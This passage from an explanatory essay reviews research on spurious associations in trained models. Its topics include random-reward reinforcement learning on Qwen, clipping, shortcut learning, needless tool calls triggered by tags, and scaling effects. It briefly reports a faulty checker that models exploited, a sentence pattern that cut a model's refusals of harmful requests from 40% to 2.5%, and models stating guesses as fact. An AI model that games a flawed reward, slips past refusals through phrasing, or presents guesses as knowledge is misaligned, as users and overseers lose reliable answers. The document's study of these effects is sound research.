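The view justifies a general readiness to form associations, but not every association that results. An animal that flees from rustles that carry a 2% risk of danger is following a good policy, but that doesn't mean a pigeon gains anything by turning in circles before food arrives, or a chatbot by mentioning goblins. Defenders can call such habits harmless by-products of a useful tendency, but they could say the same of almost any harmless error. To test the claim, researchers have to measure the harms and frequencies independently, or change them and see whether behaviour changes too. The payoff experiments do this for people and pigeons. Foster and Kokko's model shows that selection can favour frequent errors, but not that it produced any particular one.

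A policy can also stop being worthwhile. If the predators leave and the risk falls from 2% to 0.1%, each flight still loses the animal 1 unit but now prevents an average loss of only 0.1. The animal has little chance to learn this, because it runs before it can see whether anything was coming.

The simple calculation leaves out some of the harm that false associations do. Chow and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had come to believe in a useless treatment had difficulty learning that a different one worked. The false association made a real one harder to detect, and a readiness to associate is supposed to prevent people from missing real associations. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has suggested another limit, which Autzen defends with some qualifications. Natural selection can tolerate many minor errors in a mechanism that drives only one kind of behaviour, such as fleeing.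 When many different decisions depend on the same belief, an error that does little harm in one may be harmful in another, so accuracy matters more. Tülu 3's habits look more like the second case, since its tendency to write code suits programming problems but is a nuisance when someone asks for ten words and no code.

The calculation also assumes that whoever benefits from the readiness to associate is the one harmed by the mistakes. This is roughly true of an animal, which saves its own life when an association is right and wastes its own energy when it is wrong, but it is often false of a machine. When a chatbot refuses a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one, the company avoids a possible scandal and the user goes without an answer. The background rule makes all its mistakes on the minority groups. In a hospital, these would be patients whose tumours have one genetic feature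 without another that usually accompanies it, and they would not benefit from a high average score for everyone else.

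## Do random rewards create new habits or strengthen old ones?

If accidental rewards mainly determine which habits a learner forms, random rewards could establish almost any habit, and a different one in each training run. If the learner's own tendencies matter more, random rewards should mostly strengthen what it already does. The pigeon experiments gave some support to both views. Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can measure a model's habits, reward its answers at random, and measure the habits again.

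### Coin tosses in place of a checker

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They replaced the usual check for a correct final answer with several other rewards, including a coin toss for every answer. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, started at 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Change in score (percentage points) |
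|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | +27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss thus produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The probability of a reward hardly affected the final gain. When the researchers rewarded 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points. When they rewarded none, it didn't change.

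By contrast, Meta's Llama models and Ai2's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random rewards. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar data in their initial training. This fits the view that random rewards strengthen tendencies a model already has, since the rewards were equally uninformative for every model.

### A habit of writing code

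Before this training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the test problems contained Python code. The model could not run code, so it had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) Under random rewards, the share of answers with code gradually rose to 95.6%, although using code did not make a reward more likely. Correct rewards also made code more common at first, but its share fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

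To check whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python. Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same statement lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. A version of OLMo already used code in 98.0% of its answers, but it was right 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without it. Strengthening an existing habit therefore improves a model's score only if the model answers more accurately with that habit.

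Writing code explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers stopped rewarding any answer that contained the word "python", rewarding boxed answers no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still did. They suggest that training also brought out other useful behaviour, such as less repetition. Models that had never written code did not start writing it in any of the main experiments.

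### How GRPO turns a coin toss into an update

Shao and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular RL method that compares a model's answers to the same question. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward relative to the group:

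   advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the weights to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. It may make several such updates before the model writes new answers.

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

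Subtracting the average breaks the feedback loop described earlier for an algorithm without a baseline. It also rules out the idea that random rewards help because most rewarded answers happen to be correct, since Shao and colleagues point out that most penalised answers would then be correct too.

Their preferred explanation is clipping, a safeguard that keeps each round of updates small. For every token, the program calculates the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximises the smaller of two quantities:

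ratio × advantage

clipped ratio × advantage

The clipped ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. At that value, a positive advantage no longer pushes a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and a negative advantage no longer pushes it down once it has fallen by 20%.

| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

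No probability can exceed 1, so the common token never reaches its upper limit of 1.02 and random rewards can raise its probability freely. Clipping stops them from pushing it down once it falls to 0.68. The rare token is limited in both directions. Shao and colleagues propose that this asymmetry gradually strengthens whatever the model already preferred. Clipping doesn't rule out a new habit, because the limits reset whenever the model writes new answers. A token whose probability rose by the full 20% in every round would go from 0.02 to more than 0.5 in 18 rounds, but random rewards are very unlikely to produce such a run.

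Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. One way used a single update per round, so that the ratio is exactly 1 when the program calculates the update. Over 650 steps without clipping, the use of code did not rise and the score did not reliably improve. Repeat runs with other random seeds were very unstable, and some improved a great deal by chance. These results fit the accidental-reward view fairly well for training without clipping, and the own-tendencies view for training with it. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision attributes the effect to clipping.

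### Is the clipping effect too small?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping can't explain the gains. They trained the same Qwen model with closely matching settings and got the opposite result. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was on average at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changed.

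Despite that ratio, a small bias from clipping can matter in a run of several hundred steps. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update points in a random direction each time. If the clipping part has a size of 1, the ordinary part adds up to only about 17 × √n after n updates. A clipping part that always pointed the same way would add up to n, equaling the ordinary part's total after 17², or 289, updates. This comparison favors clipping, because the true ratio may be higher than 17 and the clipping part is unlikely to be perfectly consistent. The new training runs are a stronger objection to the clipping explanation than the calculation.

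Chen and colleagues found that the model concentrated on fewer kinds of answer when trained with clipping, and that its answers became more varied when trained without clipping. Scores could improve in either case, so clipping may strengthen old habits, as Shao and colleagues proposed, without being the reason for the higher scores.

Unclipped random rewards can even weaken a strong habit. Chen and colleagues calculated that, for a choice between two actions, these rewards make the choice more one-sided on average if the likelier action has a probability below about 0.82, and less one-sided if it is above that. The second result occurs because a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.90, and a coin toss moves its logit up or down by 0.5. The probability becomes either 0.94 or 0.85, which average slightly below 0.90. If language models behave similarly, random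 rewards alone would be unlikely to keep code in 95.6% of answers.

Their own explanation is that strong models lose less when rewards go to the wrong answers. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss is

c × (G − c) / G

The loss is the net support that correct answers would get from correct rewards minus what they get from random ones. If c of G answers are correct, their net support is c × (G − c) / G with correct rewards and zero on average with random ones, so the average loss equals the first amount. With 16 answers, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are correct. The formula helps to explain why the scores of stronger models fluctuate less. It doesn't explain why they rise, because random rewards give correct answers no net support on average in strong and weak models alike.

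Their experiments do show gains in models other than Qwen2.5-Math. A Llama model that had been trained on a stronger model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards. Around step 150, the updates became so large that its performance collapsed. With clipping, it also improved but did not collapse. On harder training problems, this model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early on, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated with little progress.

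### Remembered answers and low starting scores

The gains may also come from contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's initial training data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, reports that Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from part of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

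One test is whether the gains carry over to new problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a group led by Mingqi Wu used newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced lasting gains on them, but random and incorrect rewards did not. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME, a mathematics competition. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

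Some evidence doesn't fit the contamination explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it wasn't just reciting answers. Chen and colleagues also cite the improvement in the distilled Llama model, but this is weak evidence because they describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated. In any case, contamination would do more to undermine the claim that the model got better at reasoning than the claim that training strengthened an old habit, because the model could already retrieve remembered answers before it received any random rewards.

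The starting score of 49.4% may also exaggerate the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the original researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt of meaningless text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the 21.4 points gained from 300 steps of training on random rewards. It seems likely that much of the gain from training came from getting the model to use abilities that the default prompt did not bring out.

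In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report that the effect of random rewards also depends on the questions used in training. According to a summary by Mao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math improved when it received random rewards on mathematics questions. When it received random rewards on prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, it improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

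### The same answers and coin tosses for two learners

When a model writes better answers, random rewards also have better answers to strengthen. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its answers, Mao and colleagues used two versions of OLMo-2. The earlier version was saved at the end of the initial training on general text. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective collection, which included some school mathematics. Each version wrote answers to arithmetic problems, and the researchers trained both versions on each set of answers with identical random rewards. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times, with 500 updates per run, and tested the trained models on 200 other problems.

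| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. Both versions received the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from the versions themselves. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many answers are correct, so it can't account for this difference. The quality of the answers may still matter, because both versions gained more from the later version's answers.

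Luck also played a large part. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which adds about 4.2 points to the 16-run average. The average gain in that row was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs barely improved on average.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The OLMo-2 version they used, from the end of this second stage of training, started at 20.5% on real problems, and the best of its 32 runs reached 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every score they recorded stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could hardly have learned arithmetic from random tokens and random rewards, so training must have made better use of something it had already learned. The instruction presumably prompted the relevant behaviour, which random updates could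 then strengthen.

The researchers also compared correct and random rewards at many points in OLMo-2's training. Early on, neither helped. At the end of the initial training, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After the extra 5 billion tokens, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, but almost all of that gain came from four of the eight runs. This was the largest average gain among the 12 versions saved during the second stage. The other averages ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to gains well below 26.8. Only three of the 12 versions gained more than 10 points, so it would be misleading to conclude that random rewards usually improve a well-trained model.

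### Old habits and lucky runs

These experiments give no example of random rewards creating a new habit. Qwen2.5-Math already wrote code, and OLMo-2 had recently trained on school mathematics when it began to benefit. This favours the own-tendencies view, although those tendencies probably came from earlier training data. The result also follows partly from the method, because RL can only reward behaviour the model produces at least occasionally.

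A fairer test of accidental reward would be whether random rewards can make a rare habit common. The published results can't rule this out, because the researchers mainly measured test scores and the use of code. They might not have noticed if a different opening phrase had become common in each run. Someone could train the same model many times with random rewards and compare how often each version uses particular phrases. If different phrases became common in different runs, that would support the accidental-reward view.

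Accidental reward does explain the differences between runs better. The view that random rewards strengthen a model's existing tendencies explains why the later version of OLMo-2 could improve when the earlier one hardly could. It doesn't explain why one of the later version's runs reached 80.0% while most didn't improve, because these runs started from the same model and differed only in chance events such as the coin tosses.

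The role of clipping remains unsettled, because Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues obtained opposite results from similar experiments. Unclipped runs vary too much for a few runs to show what clipping does. No one has a good explanation of why scores sometimes rise on average, either. Mao and colleagues prove that, before clipping, the average update from random rewards is zero for every question, while the spread of the updates depends on the model and the question. This explains why models respond differently, but it doesn't predict that they will improve.

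Consistently wrong rewards have much clearer effects than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a faulty checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The damage depended on the extra reward that the word brought, multiplied by how often the model had used it before training. Random errors did far less damage in another experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors.

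## When associations form, and whether more capable models avoid them

Random rewards mostly strengthened habits that a model already had, so those habits must have formed earlier. An association may form early in a training run, within the first few passes over the data, and there is good evidence that simple incidental features take hold this early. An association may also form early in a system's development, when the system is small, has seen few examples and gets little feedback. If so, the problem might go away as models improve, though that depends a lot on the kind of improvement.

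### What a network learns first

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) collects earlier findings that networks trained by gradient descent learn simple functions before complex ones, for instance smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) worked out what this implies for incidental features by analysing a two-layer network during its first training steps, when it behaves almost like a linear model. Each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily during these steps, and a strong incidental feature can outgrow the core one under much the same condition as given earlier for the start of training.

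The outputs for majority and minority pictures move apart almost at once, because both features push the output for a cow on grass towards "cow", while the background of a cow on sand pushes it towards "camel". By the end of this near-linear period, if the incidental feature is much less noisy for its size than the core feature, the network's answers on the majority pictures depend almost entirely on the incidental feature.

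Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where 99.5% of the training examples in each class had the colour assigned to that class. Up to the second epoch (an epoch is one full pass through the training data), the network's output depended almost entirely on colour. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the worst group was 0.0%.

In more recent theory, the growth is even faster. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a network that had to learn whether two signals differ. The incidental signal grows exponentially in this network because it multiplies a first-layer weight by a second-layer weight, and once the two have matching signs, each makes the other grow faster. This first phase of growth occurs even when the share of conflicting examples stays constant.

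### Detecting a shortcut in the first epochs

If majority and minority examples separate so early, a developer could find the minority groups without knowing what the incidental feature is. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues used this idea in a method that trains a network for an epoch or two, clusters the examples of each class by the network's output, and then trains with the smaller clusters sampled more often. On Waterbirds, grouping the pictures after two epochs raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6%. On UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading, it rose from 28.4% to 76.9%.

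They also tried the method on a set of ordinary photographs with no known shortcut. By the eighth epoch, the clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects, and it misclassified many frogs as insects. The association lasted until the end of training. With the method, accuracy on the minority group of frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. However, these percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 pictures, which would mean the network classified just three more frogs correctly. On the benchmarks, they had used labelled groups to choose the best epoch for clustering. Here they had to inspect the clusters themselves, which is closer to what a developer would face.

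Early detection works only if the network learns the incidental feature clearly before the core one. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) showed that this doesn't always happen, using strings of +1s and −1s as data. In one task, the core rule was the product of ten entries and the incidental rule was the product of four others, which a network learns much sooner. The network learned the core rule later when the incidental rule was simpler or more strongly correlated, and even an incidental rule nearly as complex as the core one caused some delay. Correlation strength made little difference up to a threshold, after which the delay grew suddenly. Even at a correlation strength of 99%, the network eventually learned the core rule perfectly, given an unlimited supply of new examples.

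In another task, both rules had several stages, and learning each stage helped the network learn the next. Qiu and colleagues consider this closer to real data. The network learned parts of both rules at the same time, so it never knew only the incidental one. Methods that treat early mistakes as a sign of minority examples can fail completely in this case.

A developer can also check training errors too late to find a shortcut, because they no longer reveal it once the network has memorised the exceptions, as on Waterbirds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same problem on other datasets, and adds that models relied almost exclusively on the incidental feature when it was as simple as background brightness.

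### Little data, sparse feedback and rewards for outcomes

Early in its development, a system has seen so little data that many different rules fit it. If 5% of pictures contradict the background rule, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them. Irrelevant features can also match the labels by coincidence. With ten examples and 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, about ten features will match the labels exactly, while with 20 examples there will probably be none. More data quickly eliminates these coincidences, but it doesn't eliminate the link between cows and grass if the new pictures come from the same source.

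Sparse feedback has a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where one score may cover an answer that involved many separate decisions. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, four of them correct, and makes a pointless web search in about half of them. In 73% of such groups, the search will be more common among either the correct answers or the wrong ones, so the update will make searching more or less likely even though it had no effect on correctness. A small training set may not contain enough questions for these chance differences to cancel out.

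A reward based only on the final answer leaves a different gap. The chance of a reward is

P(reward) = P(search) × P(correct if searching) + P(no search) × P(correct if not searching)

If the model is right 84% of the time with or without searching, searching doesn't affect its chance of a reward. Training then doesn't discourage the searches, and no amount of extra data of the same kind will change that. Something else has to make them common in the first place, such as an association the model learned on questions where searching did help.

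### Needless searches and a meaningless tag

This happened in *Spurious Tool Use*, the experiment described earlier in which a meaningless tag prompted needless web searches. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 factual and mathematical questions and rewarded it based only on its final answer. In each run, they added an irrelevant tag to the questions of one kind.

Three of the tags had something to do with searching. One was the imitation web-index label described earlier, another was the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look up documents. When these tags marked the factual questions in training, the model later made needless searches on mathematics problems that carried them:

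| Tag | Increase in searches on harder problems (points) | Increase in searches on school problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| "REFERENCE" | 7.7 | 20.1 |

For models trained without the tags, adding one changed the search rate by less than 2 points. The web-index label barely affected accuracy on the school problems, but the answer-tag instruction lowered it from 93.4% to 81.6%. A model trained without the instruction solved 89.2% of the problems with or without it. The extra searches can't explain the whole drop, because they occurred in only 9.5% of problems and accuracy fell by 11.8 points.

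The other three tags, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested programming. When these tags marked the mathematics questions in training, the model did not learn to run needless Python code on factual questions. It did not learn much mathematics either. During training, its accuracy on mathematics stayed between about 45% and 50%, while its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a tag becomes tied to a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool well.

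Another possible explanation was that the programming tags were poor cues. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers swapped the tags, so that programming tags marked factual questions and search tags marked mathematics questions. The table gives the largest increase in needless calls in each case.

| Tagged training questions | Tag suggests the right tool | Tag suggests the other tool |
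|---|---|---|
| Factual, where the model learned to search | 39.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Mathematical, where it made little progress | 5.2 points | 2.2 points |

The same tag produced an increase of 4.1 points in a model trained without it, so the 5.2 points are not evidence of a learned habit. A substantial habit formed only when the model had learned the task and the tag already suggested the tool. All the tags were equally good predictors in the training data, so the second condition supports the view that a learner's own tendencies matter. The model presumably knew from its earlier training that a web index is related to searching.

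Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater competence may make a model more susceptible to shortcuts. Their data support a slightly different claim at least as well, that shortcuts form while a model is improving. Under GRPO, the method they used, a model that already answered every factual question correctly would receive no updates from those questions, so it would have no opportunity to associate a tag with anything. Because they tested only two tasks, it is also hard to rule out that some other difference between searching and programming explains the result.

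The strength of the correlation also mattered. Using only the answer-tag instruction, the researchers varied the share of tagged training questions that were paired with searching. At 80%, the instruction still raised needless searches by 11.7 points on the harder problems and 8.4 on the school problems. At 70%, both increases were 0.0, and at 60% and 50% they were at most 2.1. This resembles the threshold that Qiu and colleagues found in a very different network. The exact position of the drop is uncertain because there was only one run at each level.

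To remove the habit, Yang, Zhang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each needless tool call, so a correct answer with one needless search earned 0.5 instead of 1. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and the call and judged whether a competent model could have answered without the tool, which a reward for the final answer alone doesn't measure. With this penalty, the trained model searched on at most 0.3% of the tagged mathematics problems, and its accuracy held up or improved. The published results for the penalty cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether it also discouraged useful searches on factual questions.

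The experiment was small. It used one model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a single random seed per condition, and the experiments with random rewards showed how much runs can differ. The main result is more secure than these limits suggest, because it appeared in separate runs with three different search tags. Training lasted only 30 steps of 64 questions, slightly less than two passes through the data, so such a habit can form with little training.

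### Invented surnames

Other experiments have compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six facts, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability ρ, a program chose a fact based on the person's surname, and otherwise it picked at random from all the possible values. At ρ = 0.9, the surname therefore predicted the fact very well, even though it was never a reason for the fact.

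They trained small language models from scratch on texts about 10,000 of these people. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions about 5,000 of the 10,000, along with questions about people who were not in the texts, for which the right answer was "I don't know". The models should have learned to answer questions about the other 5,000 people in the texts and to decline questions about anyone else.

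As ρ rose, the models gave fewer correct answers about people in their training data and more often invented facts about people who weren't in it. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

A strong clue made the models less accurate about known people, but the paper's appendix shows that they rarely gave wrong answers. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from answering "I don't know" to questions they should have been able to answer. A likely explanation is that a strong surname link reduces how much a model needs to memorize about individuals, since the surname already gives it most of the facts. The model would then have trouble distinguishing people in its training data from people who weren't.

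When asked about strangers, the models tended to give whatever answer the surname suggested. This was a reasonable guess, since the surname was right more than 90% of the time in training when ρ was 0.9, but the models were wrong to present it as knowledge. Common methods for detecting invented answers, many of which look for low confidence, also worked much less well as ρ rose. Wang and colleagues proved a related result for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide networks. If a pattern predicts the answer 99% of the time, a model that generalises well will be about as confident on new cases as on cases it has seen. The theorem doesn't directly cover language models, but it helps explain why generalising better might not help.

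Wang and colleagues then tested four existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, on factual questions. They could no longer control the correlation, so they measured how often the subjects of a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The greater this overlap, the more confident and consistent the models' answers were. When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as strongly with the Association as with the Academy.

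The overlap is only a rough substitute for ρ, since correct answers often share articles with the question too. This part of the study shows that the problem may also occur in large models. It can't show whether size makes the problem better or worse, because the four models differ in much more than size.

### Sentence patterns that stand for subjects

Grammar can be an incidental feature too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question is nonsense, but it has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first. The model may have learned to associate that sequence with questions about countries.

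To test this, they built a dataset of 21,606 examples in which each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, always appeared in its own sentence pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on it and then asked for the same facts in the usual pattern or in one borrowed from another subject. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern | Usual pattern with opposite meaning | Reworded question, same subject |
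|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 84% |

A borrowed pattern hurt the largest model more than the smallest. The fourth column shows what happened when the researchers replaced words with their opposites. The expected answer no longer made sense, but all three models still gave it about nine times in ten. Larger models handled rewording better, at least when the new wording stayed within the same subject. When random words filled the usual pattern, the models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time, and the largest model did so least often, so the Paris example is not typical.

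Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks such as judging whether a tweet is positive. When they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with some patterns and 36% with others. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the 69% came from patterns with which GPT-4o had already answered correctly and the 36% from patterns with which it had failed. Almost any model that is sensitive to wording would show a gap under this procedure. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not confirm what GPT-4o's training data contained.

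Sentence patterns can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when Shaib and colleagues put a pattern from a set of reasoning exercises in front of each request. A pattern from mathematics problems raised refusals to 48.1%.

The evidence from larger models is similar. Murray and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which were fine-tuned on the same examples. All three had learned the associations tested, which included giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian and using a particular format for mathematics when the question included a character's life story. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size.

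### Model size and minority groups

In image classification, an older result suggests that larger networks can do worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes, giving minority examples extra weight so that every group counted equally. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the smallest group. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new pictures. The wide networks made no errors in training but had a worst-group error above 60% on new pictures. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training pictures did better than 42.4%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

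Their explanation is that a large network learns the rule that leaves the fewest exceptions to memorise. In the earlier example of 1,000 cows and camels, suppose that shape is unclear in 10% of the pictures in every group. A rule based on shape then fails on 100 pictures, and a rule based on background fails on 50. A small network can't memorise these exceptions, so it does better with the shape rule, which has an error of 10% when every group is weighted equally, compared with 50% for the background rule. A large network can memorise the exceptions and reach zero training error with either rule. It learns the background rule because that leaves only 50 pictures to memorise instead of 100.

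This also explains why discarding training data can help. If a developer discards majority pictures until each group has 25, the background rule fails on 50 of the remaining 100 pictures and the shape rule on 10, so the large network has less to memorise if it uses shape. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on less than 5% of the data in this way did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. In simulations, increasing model size did harm only when the majority was large enough and the incidental feature informative enough. With equal groups, larger models did better.

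The result applies to training with extra weight on the minority. Without that weight, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) also examined training without the extra weight, across several types of image and language models. Larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. The improvement was most consistent for models that had already trained on other data, which suggests that earlier training may matter more than size.

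A much larger comparison was less encouraging. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match pictures with text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They did not train the models on the test datasets, so any shortcuts came from the models' original training on web data. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that a larger model or dataset always went with a better score.

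| What was larger | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Worst group, one misleading feature | Worst group, two misleading features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model did better on ordinary pictures 25 times. On UrbanCars, the dataset with two misleading features, it did better 12 times and worse 13 times. The larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average there, but with such an even split, the effect of size looks more unpredictable than consistently harmful.

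The choice of data made a larger difference. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% in the worst group of UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. These averages come from different sets of models, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the gap to filtering alone. Their more closely matched comparisons still favour larger and better-filtered datasets. Models may also score low on UrbanCars for reasons other than a shortcut, such as difficulty telling a jeep from a compact car.

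### More ways to be right and more cues to notice

There is a reasonable case that capability should help. A model that has already learned what animals look like may find shape as easy to use as grass, so its preference for simple features would no longer favour the background. This would explain why earlier training helped in the experiments by Pham and colleagues. It also fits the finding that larger OLMo-2 models handled rewording better. A capable model often has several good ways to reach an answer, so it can ignore a tag.

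But the same abilities let a model detect and use more cues. The web-index label could only have a strong effect on a model that had learned what a web index was. A large network can also keep a bad rule by memorizing its exceptions, when a small network would have had to abandon the rule. And if the incidental feature is informative, using it improves the score on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a simple class of models, reducing reliance on the incidental feature can increase the ordinary test error. In such cases, training a more capable learner only to reduce that error would not discourage it from using the feature.

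This partly supports the view that greater sensitivity brings false associations with it, since a learner that detects more real patterns in its data will also find more incidental ones. Better discrimination doesn't solve the problem, because the link between grass and cows really is in the pictures. To prefer shape, a model needs other evidence that shape is what matters, such as counterexamples, earlier training on different data, or a reward that penalises acting for the wrong reason.

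*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) provides a small example with reward models that evaluate answers about pictures. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly in the hardest tests on unfamiliar data, although the largest was best overall. A training method designed to counter shortcuts raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively. The largest model gained the most, perhaps because relying on the shortcut had left more of its ability unused.

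None of these controlled comparisons included the most capable recent systems. Shaib and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length before answering, which might catch some of these errors or find new cues to rely on. The search of commercial models described earlier found unwanted habits in all of them, but it could not compare versions that differed only in capability. Such a comparison would require training models of several sizes on the same data until they were equally good at the task, then counting how often each followed an irrelevant tag.

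## Why a learned association outlasts its cause

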